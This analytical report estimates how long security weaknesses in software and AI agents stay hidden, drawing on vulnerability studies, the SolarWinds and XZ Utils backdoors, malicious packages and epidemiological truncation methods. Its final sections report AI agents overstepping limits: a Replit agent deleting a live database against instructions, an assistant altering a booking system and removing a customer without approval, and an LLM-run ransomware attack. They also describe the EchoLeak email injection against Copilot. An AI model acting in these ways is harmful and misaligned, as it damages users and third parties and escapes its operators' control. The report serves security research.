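GitHub reports that a vulnerability in an open-source package typically goes undetected for 218 weeks. That is 1,526 days, close to the mean of 1,501 days in the 11 large projects, but the agreement is partly luck. Advisories often list a flaw as affecting every version up to a certain number, and GitHub counted from the first of those versions, although the flaw may have entered much later. GitHub says in a footnote that its method "likely skews long".

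Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) found an even longer delay in *Original Sin of npm*, which examined 1,515 flaws in packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The median time from the first affected release to publication of the flaw was 71 months, and the median time to a fix was 59 months. They used a survival method that includes unfixed flaws, which is better than averaging only the fixed ones. But their start date also depends on the version ranges in advisories, so their estimates probably have the same upward bias as GitHub's.

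A flaw's severity seems to be a poor predictor of how long it stays hidden. GitHub found that critical flaws surfaced sooner than others, but Robinson and colleagues found that critical flaws took about four months longer to reach the public databases.

Some recent studies report far shorter lags because they start counting only once someone has noticed the flaw, which leaves out the years before that. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from the first trace of a flaw on GitHub, such as a bug report or a proposed fix, to its public disclosure. Across 20,951 flaws the median was 35 days and the mean 219, and 15.4% took at least a year. The team read the discussions of 94 of these slow cases and found that the median time to a patch was 9 days, while the median time to disclosure was 619. Developers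 had often misjudged how serious the flaw was or reported it late. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 34 days from the first public mention of a flaw to the last repair in a project.

Governments and criminals sometimes find a software flaw and keep it secret. Security researchers call the flaw a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon analysed 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws) that a private group had collected over 14 years. The flaws remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average after their private discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed hidden for more than nine and a half years. The full lag is longer, because these figures exclude the time before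 the group found each flaw.

Ablon also reports that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock of flaws in a typical year. An exponential curve with a mean of 6.9 years would put the yearly share at about 13%. The lower figure is a median over one-year periods, so it may understate the average if discoveries came in bursts. Anyone who uses either figure as a yearly discovery rate should specify which one.

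Other evidence suggests that zero-days stay hidden for less time. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes the head of a company that sells them, who put the average at about one year and the maximum at three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the RAND collection small and potentially idiosyncratic. It also notes that the study counts flaws that became public, so it would miss any that a rival spy agency found and kept secret. A later RAND report put the cost of keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years at anywhere from $125 million to $375 million, partly because nobody knows how long the underlying flaws will last.

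### SolarWinds and XZ Utils, stage by stage

Two supply-chain compromises have public records detailed enough to date almost every step. SolarWinds sells a network-monitoring product called Orion. Attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into Orion while SolarWinds was building it, so customers received the code in an official, digitally signed update. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its overworked maintainer, gained the right to publish releases, and then added a backdoor that opened a hidden way into systems that installed it. The SolarWinds dates below come mainly from the company's January 2021 account, and the XZ Utils dates come from the project's public code and mailing lists.

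| Stage | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's first known step | 4 Sep 2019: enters the company's network | 29 Oct 2021: offers a first, harmless improvement |
| Preparation | 12 Sep to 4 Nov 2019: tests whether changes to Orion go unnoticed | 18 Mar 2023: publishes a first release as co-maintainer |
| Malicious code ready | 20 Feb 2020 | 23 Feb 2024 |
| Users can install it | 26 Mar 2020 | 24 Feb 2024 |
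| Discovery | 12 Dec 2020: SolarWinds learns of it | 28 Mar 2024: an outside engineer warns Linux distributors |
| Public disclosure | 13 Dec 2020 | 29 Mar 2024 |
| Malicious release to disclosure | 262 days | 34 days |
| First known step to disclosure | 466 days | 882 days |

The SolarWinds compromise stayed hidden longer than the XZ Utils one when measured from the malicious release, but XZ Utils stayed hidden longer when measured from the attacker's first step. For a company that installed the software, the release is the right starting point because the attack had not affected its systems before then. Someone who wants to catch the attacker during preparation would count from the first step. The date used for that step may be too late for SolarWinds, whose chief executive said in May 2021 that the attackers might have been inside since January 2019.

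Outsiders uncovered both compromises by following up an odd symptom. The security firm FireEye was investigating a break-in on its own network when it traced the intruders to Orion. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He found the backdoor while most of the affected Linux systems had it only in their test versions. If the backdoor had run faster, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so its discovery after 34 days involved a good deal of luck.

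People can also notice a symptom without finding its cause. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from a trial copy of Orion in May 2020, more than six months before the disclosure. Investigators contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers looked for a flaw in the code and found none. Nobody traced the traffic to the planted code, so the compromise stayed hidden.

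Planted code can also come to light when developers revise the program. Lohn estimated how often they get the chance, by measuring how much of each version of Firefox survives in later ones. The share that developers have changed after *n* new versions is roughly

P(*n*) = *A*(1 − e^(−λ*n*))

where *A* is the share they will ever change and λ is the rate per version. Lohn assumes that developers notice well-disguised code only if they edit that exact line, and obvious code if they edit anything in the same file. For Firefox's C++ code, *A* is 0.78 for lines and 0.87 for files, and λ is 0.037 and 0.30. After ten versions, developers would therefore have had a chance to notice about 24% of well-disguised insertions and 83% of obvious ones.

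The model assumes that some code is never revised, so the longer planted code has survived, the more likely it is to be in a part that nobody touches. Its discovery rate therefore falls over time, which contradicts the constant rate that fits accidental flaws. The model also describes only opportunities for discovery, which developers can miss. In 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper disclosed two pieces of malicious code that had been in its firewall software for years. One subtly weakened the encryption, and the other was a fixed password that even a casual reader of the code could have spotted.

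### Malicious packages in public registries

Anyone can upload a package to npm or PyPI, the main registry for Python. Attackers mainly exploit this by uploading a new package under a name people might type by mistake, or by stealing a developer's credentials and publishing a malicious version of an existing package.

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) covers 174 malicious packages that attackers uploaded to npm, PyPI and RubyGems between 2015 and 2019. The packages were available for an average of 209 days before they were publicly reported, with a median of 67 days and a maximum of 1,216. An attacker had taken over the longest-lived package after its original owner abandoned it. Of the 174 packages, 61% had misleading names.

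The study identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain copies of only 174, mostly from mirrors, which are copies of a registry on other servers. A package that npm deleted within an hour is less likely to have reached a mirror, so the sample probably contains too many long-lived ones. The cases are also not independent, because 157 of the 174 share code or links with others. One Python package stole encryption keys for a year without anyone noticing. Its author then published a second package that relied on it, and someone reported both within two weeks.

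The newest measured lags are much shorter. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The affected packages include axios, a very widely used JavaScript library, and LiteLLM, which many developers use to connect programs to AI models. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days.

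Both samples are tiny. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) counts 20,481 reports of malware on npm and 8,966 on PyPI.

### Whether scanning cut months to hours

Registries and security firms now scan new uploads automatically for suspicious code. The medians of 67 days and 3.1 hours describe different kinds of attack, so the drop doesn't show how much this scanning has helped. Most packages in the older sample were new ones with misleading names, which few people installed. The newer sample consists of existing packages, many of them popular, so thousands of users may download a bad version within minutes, and some will notice.

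The newer sample also contains evidence against the claim. Santos-Grueiro calculates that users who waited one day before installing any new release would have avoided 36 of the 41 malicious ones. The other five came from two incidents in 2024 and 2025. So every malicious release from the 2018 and 2021 incidents was offline within a day, at a time when the typical package in the older sample stayed up for months. Scanning cannot explain the short lags that popular packages already had in 2018.

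Scanning has probably shortened the lag for obscure packages, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with only two false alarms a day to review. *MalGuard* (2025) describes another that checked all 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks. Its developers confirmed and reported 113 malicious packages, and PyPI removed 109. Scanners can evidently find such packages within weeks of upload, but outsiders still had to report them, and neither study gives the time from upload to removal.

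Some malicious packages go undetected for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It had been on PyPI since March 2021 and had 37,100 downloads by the time it was discovered in November 2024.

A proper test would take the upload and removal times of all the reported packages, separate hijacked packages from new ones, and compare how long each kind stayed up just before and after a registry introduced a scanner. Until someone does this, "hours or days" is a fair description of the lag for hijacked popular packages, but a guess for the rest.

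Registry scanning cannot catch some flaws and compromises. SolarWinds delivered its compromised update directly to customers, so the update never passed through a public registry. Linux distributors took XZ Utils from its own maintainers, and part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public source code. Malware scanners look for malicious code, so they are not built to find accidental flaws. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) points out that the danger in a skill, an add-on that teaches an agent a task, may lie in its plain-language instructions, which a search for harmful code can miss.

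Scanners may examine a malicious package and still miss the attack. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, 41% of the packages did harm only under certain conditions, such as the presence of another package or a certain balance in a cryptocurrency wallet. A scanner that runs such a package in a test environment may detect nothing unusual. Removing the package from the registry does not end the exposure, because copies remain on mirrors and on the machines of everyone who installed it.

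Checking who published a release is an alternative to examining its code. Many projects let an automated build service publish for them, and the registry records this. The package manager pnpm can refuse a release whose record is weaker than those of earlier versions. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but that the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it with the access they already had. In a wider count of malware reports, attackers had published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own build services, and the rule flagged none of them.

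Waiting a day is simpler and would have worked better in these 12 incidents, but it depends on someone else examining the release in the meantime. It would not have helped against SolarWinds, where the lag was 262 days.

### Choosing a reference class

An agent deployment can contain both accidental and planted flaws. The shop's over-broad credential is an accident that nobody has yet exploited, so its lag should resemble those of accidental flaws more than those of hijacked packages. A malicious tool that the shop installs from a public registry belongs with the planted packages, and its lag depends heavily on its popularity. The table lists the candidates.

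| Reference class | Interval measured | Median or range | Sample | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental flaws, large C and C++ projects | Flawed change to last repair | Median 1,078 days; project means 758 to 3,169 | Alexopoulos and colleagues: 5,436 flaws, 11 projects | Omits flaws nobody has found |
| Accidental flaws, open-source packages | First affected version to disclosure | Typically 218 weeks | GitHub: advisories from six package systems | Start date often too early |
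| Accidental flaws, npm | First affected release to publication | Median 71 months | Robinson and colleagues: 1,515 flaws | Start date probably too early |
| Privately held zero-days | Private discovery to public knowledge | Mean 6.9 years; middle half 1.5 to 9.5 | Ablon: 207 exploits | One group's collection |
| Flaws that developers have already discussed | First trace on GitHub to disclosure | Median 35 days | Sridharkumar and colleagues: 20,951 flaws | Omits the time before anyone noticed |
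| Flaws already public | First public mention to last repair | Median 34 days | Przymus and colleagues: about 22,700 flaws | Omits repairs more than a year after publication |
| Code planted by a vendor's intruder or a trusted maintainer | Malicious release to disclosure | 34 and 262 days | XZ Utils and SolarWinds | Two famous cases |
| Malicious packages, 2015 to 2019 | Upload to public report | Median 67 days; maximum 1,216 | *Backstabber's Knife Collection*: 174 packages | Favours packages that stayed up long enough for someone to copy them |
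| Hijacked packages, 2018 to 2026 | Upload to removal | Median 3.1 hours; known maximum 2.5 days | Santos-Grueiro: 41 releases, 12 incidents | Favours well-known packages and documented attacks |

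## Correcting the record for weaknesses nobody has found yet

Almost every figure in the older record comes from weaknesses that somebody eventually found, which makes the lag look too short. The error could be much larger for agents because most deployments are still new. Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak, when they try to estimate how long an infection takes to cause symptoms but can see only the people who have already fallen ill.

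The error can affect policy. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020) studied 65 early COVID-19 cases linked to Wuhan. They estimated an average incubation period of 3.49 days before correcting for cases that had not yet appeared, and 4.69 days after. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) point out that the uncorrected estimate would have suggested a quarantine of ten days to cover 99% of cases, and the corrected one 14 days.

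### Why cases are missing

Right truncation removes every case whose lag is longer than the time available to observe it. For example, *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* uses records of 295 people who caught HIV from blood transfusions and had an AIDS diagnosis by 1986. Someone infected in 1984 could be in those records only if AIDS developed within about two years.

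Censoring is milder, because the analyst knows that a case exists but not exactly how long it lasted. GitGuardian, for example, knows only that the keys from 2022 that still work have lasted more than three years. The start of a case can be uncertain too. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues often found several code changes that might have introduced a flaw, so they ran their analysis with both the earliest and the latest. Standard survival methods can handle censored cases, but Charniga and colleagues warn that discarding them as incomplete introduces right truncation.

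Selective disclosure keeps some cases out of the record permanently. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that California requires companies to notify its attorney general only of breaches that affect more than 500 residents. In 2021, 17 of the 54 US states and territories listed in the paper required no such notice. Neither waiting longer nor a statistical correction based on delays can recover these cases.

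Reporting delay is the time a case takes to reach the record. In *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, Sangari and Dallal (2022) give the example of Marriott's major breach, which happened in 2014 and became public in 2018. Part of such a delay passes before the company knows about the breach, and part while it investigates or keeps quiet. Even entries in the public catalogue of software flaws are delayed. In *Vulnerability Forecasting*, Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020) found that the time from reserving an entry to publishing it had a median of 51 days, a mean of 162 days and a maximum of 17 years.

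### How late reports can reverse a trend

Insurers need to know how many breaches have happened that they have not yet heard about. In *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024) counted 91 US breaches that occurred in January 2022 and became public by the end of that year. Only five of them became public in January. The 91 is an undercount because the team excluded every breach with a delay of more than one year, a typical reserve period for insurers.

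The usual correction comes from insurance. Avanzi and colleagues applied it to breach notices in eight US states. They built a table with a row for the breaches from each quarter and a column for each further quarter that passed before notification. The rows for old quarters are nearly complete, while those for recent quarters are blank on the right. The team estimated the missing entries from how the older rows had filled in. They found that companies report at least 80% of breaches within a year and 90% within 18 months. The raw counts fell after 2020, but they rose once the team added the estimated missing breaches. Sangari and Dallal found the same reversal after 2016 in a different collection of incidents. A drop in reported agent failures over recent quarters would therefore be poor evidence that agents had become safer.

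The correction assumes that recent rows will fill up as older ones did, or that the analyst has properly modelled any change in how they fill. In the eight states, the share of breaches reported in the quarter they occurred fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. Avanzi and colleagues could not tell whether companies were discovering breaches later or reporting them later, because most states do not publish the date of discovery.

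Sangari and Dallal tested their correction by predicting what the counts would be a year later. Their predictions from the data for the end of 2017 were too low for the most recent months. Most of their predictions from the data for a year later were too high, although those for the most recent months were close. The direction of the trend was the same in both tests, but the size of the correction varied a lot.

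All these delays start with a breach. For an agent, the years in which a weakness sits unused come on top of them.

### How growth shortens the lags in the record

Suppose organisations introduce weaknesses at a rate that grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(*rs*) at date *s*, and that each hidden weakness surfaces at a constant rate *k*. The true mean lag is then 1/*k*.

A weakness can be in today's record with a lag of *t* only if somebody introduced it at least *t* ago. Because of the growth, the number introduced by that date is smaller than the number introduced by today, by a factor of e^(−*rt*). Among those old enough, lags of length *t* occur with density *k*e^(−*kt*). Multiplying the two gives the distribution of lags in the record:

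e^(−*rt*) × *k*e^(−*kt*) = *k*e^(−(*k*+*r*)*t*)

This is an exponential curve with rate *k* + *r* instead of *k*, so

mean lag seen so far = 1/(*k* + *r*)

Adding up the expression over all values of *t* gives the share of weaknesses that have surfaced:

share surfaced = *k*/(*k* + *r*)

*Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) describes the same effect for disease. During an outbreak, most people who could infect others caught the disease recently, so tracing patients back to their infectors yields too many short intervals. The paper's correction also multiplies by e^(−*rt*), and in its simplest model the recovery rate takes the place of *k*.

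If weaknesses in agents had the mean lifetime of 1,501 days that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured for software flaws, *k* would be 0.243 a year. If the number of agent deployments doubled every six months, and weaknesses grew at the same rate, *r* would be 1.386 a year. The mean lag in the record would then be 1/1.629 years, or about 224 days, and only about 15% of the weaknesses would have surfaced. An observer relying on that record could report that weaknesses in agents come to light in seven months on average, when the true average was four years.

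More cases would not fix this, because the average in the record will stay near 224 days as long as growth continues at the same pace. Once growth slows, the average will rise, and it may look as if defenders are getting worse at finding weaknesses even though nothing about discovery has changed.

### Why the correction is fragile

In principle, an analyst can reverse the calculation. If *m* is the mean lag in the record, in years, then *k* = 1/*m* − *r*. The table applies this formula to deployments that double every six months.

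| Mean lag in the record | True mean lag | Share surfaced | Still hidden for every 100 found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days | 5 months | 62% | 61 |
| 150 days | 11 months | 43% | 132 |
| 200 days | 2.3 years | 24% | 315 |
| 224 days | 4.1 years | 15% | 570 |
| 250 days | 13 years | 5% | 1,860 |

The mean lag in the record can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 263 days here, even if weaknesses take centuries to surface. Near that limit, a small change in the recorded mean produces a large change in the estimated true mean. For example, raising the recorded mean from 200 to 250 days raises the estimate from about 2.3 years to about 13.

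Chance alone causes differences of that size. In a record of 100 independent cases with a mean of 224 days, the 95% margin of error is about 44 days. The lower end of that range, about 180 days, implies a true mean of about 1.6 years. The upper end, about 268 days, is above the ceiling, so the data would set no upper limit on the true mean.

The growth rate matters just as much. If deployments double every seven months rather than six, a record mean of 224 days implies a true mean of 2.3 years instead of 4.1. If they double every five months, the record mean cannot exceed 220 days, so no discovery rate fits. Nobody has a count of agent deployments precise enough to distinguish doubling times one month apart.

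Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, found this problem in real data. Their data covered 304 people in the UK who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, on average 7.1 days after their symptoms began. When they estimated the epidemic's growth rate from the same data, they got 0.11 a day, and one of their models put the true average at 19 days. With an earlier published growth rate of 0.14 a day, the same model gave 36 days.

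The formula also assumes that growth began long ago. Suppose the first agents went into service only three years ago and everything else in the example is the same. The mean lag in the record would be about 200 days rather than 224, because no recorded lag can yet exceed three years. An analyst who put 200 days into the formula would estimate the true mean at 2.3 years, when it is still 4.1.

Several other assumptions may fail:

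- Weaknesses grow in step with deployments. If newer agents come with safer defaults, weaknesses will grow more slowly than deployments do.
- The discovery rate is the same for every weakness, at every age and in every year. A new scanning tool or attack technique would change it.
- Every weakness stays in place until it surfaces. If organisations retire agents at a rate of one a year, so that an agent lasts a year on average, the record's mean falls to 139 days and only about a fifth of the weaknesses ever surface.
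- Each discovery enters the record at once, without reporting delay or selective disclosure.

For these reasons, early data on agents cannot establish the length of the lag without other evidence. A mean lag of seven or eight months in the record is compatible with a true mean of two years, or with one longer than the time most companies keep their software.

### When some weaknesses are much harder to find

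The shop's over-broad credential might be noticed within months because security tools look for them, but a flaw that depends on an unusual combination of tools could go unnoticed for decades. Suppose half of all weaknesses each surface at a rate of 2 per year, for a mean lag of six months, and the other half at 0.1 per year, for a mean lag of ten years.

After one year, 13.5% of the easy-to-find weaknesses are still hidden, compared with 90.5% of the hard ones, so about 87% of those still hidden are hard to find. The average discovery rate for the hidden weaknesses falls from 1.05 a year at the start to about 0.35 after one year and 0.14 after two. It falls because people have found most of the easy ones, not because any individual weakness has become harder to find.

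Nearly half of all weaknesses would surface in the first year, but only about 10% of the original total would surface in the second. An observer who watched only the first year might wrongly expect most of the remaining weaknesses to surface in the second.

Growth makes the record even more misleading. If introductions double every six months, about 90% of the discovered weaknesses are the easy kind, and the mean lag in the record is 122 days. Applying the previous section's formula, which assumes a single discovery rate, gives an estimate of about seven and a half months, but the real mean is five and a quarter years. Correcting for growth while ignoring the mixture removes only a small part of the error.

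Mixtures like this occur. Sangari and Dallal found two peaks in their reporting delays, which they interpreted as two groups of incidents, one that organisations discovered almost at once (between 8% and 18% of the total) and one that took much longer to discover. They also found that very different settings for their model fitted the observed delays about equally well but gave different estimates of how many incidents had delays longer than any in the data. GitGuardian's leaked keys may be another mixture, since owners who cancelled a key mostly did so early.

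Seaman and colleagues warn about the same possibility in medicine, where a few patients might survive for a long time on ventilators. A model can match every delay observed so far and still be badly wrong about those not yet observed. A curve that fits the early failures therefore doesn't show that agents' weaknesses surface quickly, because it has been tested only on weaknesses that have already surfaced.

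### Working backwards, as with AIDS

In the 1980s, health officials could count AIDS diagnoses but not HIV infections, most of which had caused no symptoms yet. Brookmeyer and Gail proposed a way to estimate infections from diagnoses, called back-calculation, which Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence*, later developed further. It uses the fact that the diagnoses in any year come from infections in all earlier years:

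*D*(*t*) = ∫ *I*(*s*) *f*(*t* − *s*) d*s*

Here *D*(*t*) is the rate of diagnosis at time *t*, *I*(*s*) is the rate of infection at an earlier time *s*, and *f* is the distribution of the delay from infection to diagnosis. Someone who knows *D* and *f* can search for the infection history that best reproduces the diagnoses, then calculate how many infected people have yet to fall ill.

The delay distribution has to come from somewhere else. *When Did HIV Incidence Peak in Harare, Zimbabwe?* used deaths in place of diagnoses and took survival times from studies that had followed infected people. It then checked the model's estimate of how many people were living with HIV against separate survey data, since the death records could not test it. *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population in Belgium* assumed a median of ten years from infection to diagnosis for people who already had AIDS when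 diagnosed, and three months for people diagnosed during recent infection. It estimated the delay for everyone else from the data.

For agents, *D* would be the rate of visible failures and *I* the rate at which people introduce weaknesses. But nobody has followed a large group of agents with known weaknesses for years, so *f* has to come from older technology, and the estimate depends heavily on which lag is chosen. If deployments double every six months and people have found 100 weaknesses, about 315 more are hidden if the true mean lag is 2.3 years, and about 1,860 if it is 13 years. Back-calculation estimates the number of hidden weaknesses from an assumed lag, so it cannot check whether that lag is correct.

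The correction is also least reliable for the recent past. If a typical weakness takes four years to surface, this year's failures tell us very little about how many weaknesses people introduced this year. This is a particular problem for agents, because most of their weaknesses would have been introduced recently.

An outside estimate of the backlog would help. Auditors could inspect a random sample of agents and count those with over-broad credentials, or a company could plant known flaws and see how many its testers find.

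### What an analyst can do

If the record includes the start date of each weakness, the analyst can use more than the average lag. A truncation-adjusted likelihood compares each lag with the longest one that could have been observed. For a weakness with lag *t* that somebody introduced *a* ago, the contribution is

*f*(*t*)/*F*(*a*)

where *f* is the assumed distribution of lags and *F*(*a*) is the chance of a lag no longer than *a*. A 30-day lag in an agent that is 40 days old is weak evidence that lags are short, since nothing above 40 days was possible. The same lag in a three-year-old agent is much better evidence. The analyst looks for the distribution that makes the whole set of lags most likely. This requires no estimate of the growth rate, which removes one source of the fragility above.

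Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues tested the method in simulations in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (2014). In one set, the observation window covered only a quarter of all lags. Without the adjustment, the estimated rate was about eleven times too high with either 100 or 500 cases. With it, the estimate was on average 60% too high for 100 cases and 14% for 500. However, the software had trouble finding a best answer in 224 of the 1,000 smaller samples. When the window covered 80% of all lags, the adjusted method had almost no bias.

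They then applied it to 64 French patients who developed lymphoma after treatment with a group of anti-inflammatory drugs. The unadjusted mean was 135 weeks under two of their three models. The adjusted mean depended on the shape of the curve.

| Assumed curve | Adjusted mean | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weibull, in which the rate can rise or fall with time | 193 weeks | 150 to 432 |
| Log-logistic, in which the rate can rise and then fall | 567 weeks | 207 to 1.8 trillion |
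| Exponential, with a constant rate | 581 weeks | 264 to 7,528 |

The Weibull curve fit the data best within the observed range. Still, 64 cases over ten years left the mean anywhere from four to eleven years, and most kinds of agent failure have a worse record than that. In the COVID-19 data, Seaman and colleagues estimated that between 21% and 88% of deaths came more than 30 days after the first symptoms, depending on the model and method, compared with 2% in the uncorrected sample.

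The growth formula and the truncation-adjusted likelihood are different ways to account for the same missing cases, so it is a mistake to use both. Charniga and colleagues warn that combining the two kinds of correction early in an outbreak makes the delay look too long. They recommend following cases forward from their start date and adjusting for truncation.

Grouping agents by deployment date avoids some of the modelling. An analyst could count how many agents deployed in the first quarter of 2025 had a visible failure within 12 months, then compare them with agents from the first quarter of 2026 at the same age. Growth doesn't distort the comparison, because each group has had the same time to fail. Agents without a visible failure stay in their group as censored cases.

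This requires a list of deployments that includes the ones with no known problems, which a company or an insurer may have but the public does not. The result is a failure rate per deployment, not a lag per weakness, unless an audit shows how many of the agents had a weakness at the start. A group that is two years old provides no direct evidence about the third year. If the analyst uses older groups to fill that gap, a change in discovery or reporting will distort the estimate, as it could have for the breach notices.

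Reporting bounds is the most cautious choice. Without assuming a particular curve, an analyst can estimate only how lags are distributed among weaknesses that surface within the longest period observed. Suppose that period is three years, and half of the weaknesses that surface in that time do so in the first eight months. If all weaknesses surface within three years, the median lag is eight months. If only 40% do, 20% surface within eight months and the median is beyond three years. The analyst can report both results with the share assumed in each, and let readers judge which share is plausible.

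Such bounds avoid false precision but can be too wide to use. An insurer can't set a premium if the median lag could be anywhere from eight months to ten years. Narrowing the range takes information beyond the early failures, such as an audit of agents that seem to be working well, or a good reason to think that agents resemble one of the older technologies. The bounds also fail if the recorded cases are unrepresentative. If companies disclose quick discoveries but keep quiet about a credential that stayed exposed for three years, even the eight-month figure will be too low.

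## What dated agent failures show so far

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 incidents involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged reports of the same event. They left out another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them.

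Every entry has a link and a supporting quotation, but the quoted claim may still be wrong. One person assigned the labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked them all. The check therefore doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree. The team discloses that its employer sells security products for agents.

### Real harm and demonstrated harm

Kumar and colleagues sort events by how they became known. They count harm as realised only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence.

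| How the event came to light | Events | With realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Two cases from 2025 illustrate the difference between a demonstrated vulnerability and actual harm. In June, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything. Nobody documented any harm to a customer from this attack, called EchoLeak. In July, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database with no attacker involved, during a code freeze and despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

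### Failures without an attacker

Of the 184 events with realised harm, 87 (47%) had no attacker. That share is a little too high for software agents, because the paper's subtotals imply that 44 of the 92 failures without an attacker involved physical machines that do not use generative AI. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 34 of 81 harmful events (42%) had no attacker.

In a notice of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described a more everyday case, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

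Such failures can shorten the lag because an agent can turn its own excessive access into a failure during ordinary work, whereas most weaknesses in the older record caused no harm until an outsider found them. If attackers would expose the shop's over-broad credential at the earlier rate of 0.05 per month, and the agent's own mistakes would expose it at 0.03, the combined rate is 0.08 and the mean lag falls from 20 months to 12.5.

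Security tests can miss this kind of failure. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case contains an attacker's instruction.

### Why the registry gives no failure rates

Nobody knows how many agents were in use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The 87 harmful failures that involved no attacker could have come from ten thousand deployments or ten million.

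The numerator is unreliable too, because it depends on who publishes. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 events in which a generative agent acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Leaving that website out raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. One researcher can therefore make agents look safer by publishing more demonstrations. Companies also seldom report attacks that their controls stopped. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one event, just as one deleted database does.

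Differences in event type could mislead an insurer who compares harm rates across kinds of agent. Among those 336 events, 54% of the ones with fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, compared with 8% of the ones with simple assistants. Most of the events with assistants are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the agent. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of event types, the shares involving harm were 45% and 42%.

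The registry also lacks some information needed to study the lag. The fields the team describes do not include the date when a weakness began, so a forecaster has to go through the cases one at a time to find dates. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 entries, so nobody can use the registry to count how many of these agents had a credential like the shop's.

### An old flaw in an AI-run attack

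A flaw in Langflow, a popular open-source tool for building agents, let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, a fix came out in April 2025, and in May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

More than a year later, an attacker used the same flaw to begin what the security firm Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July 2026, is Sysdig's account of the attack, titled with the firm's name for the attacker. The attacking agent entered a Langflow server, collected the credentials stored there and moved on to its real target, a separate production database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals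 and then deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

Clark infers from the code left behind that a model ran the attack. The code contained explanations of each step, and a working correction came 31 seconds after one failed login. Sysdig could not see how the attacker had set up the agent, so a person may have done more than the code shows.

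Fourteen months is an uncertain estimate of the lag from the fix to the attack. O'Reilly writes that the owner never updated the server, but Clark gives only times of day for the intrusion, not a calendar date, and mentions similar behaviour in sessions weeks apart. The first visit could have been well before July.

The Langflow server may also have been a honeypot. Clark mentions a "jail" in which the agent saved a stolen file, and text planted for the agent to read. Clark doesn't call the server a honeypot, but if it was one, Sysdig left the flaw open on purpose, and the 14 months don't show how long anyone neglected to fix it.

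The victim's lag is separate, and nobody can calculate it because there is no record of when the owner exposed the administrator account. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password. O'Reilly says a human operator had it from an earlier breach, while Clark, who had the first-hand evidence, says its origin is unknown. Clark also blames two older problems in Nacos, the configuration service on the same server: a vulnerability from 2021 and a default key that has been public since 2020. But in Clark's account of the session, the server rejected a token forged with the default key because its owner had set a different one. The exposed administrator account probably mattered more than the Nacos problems.

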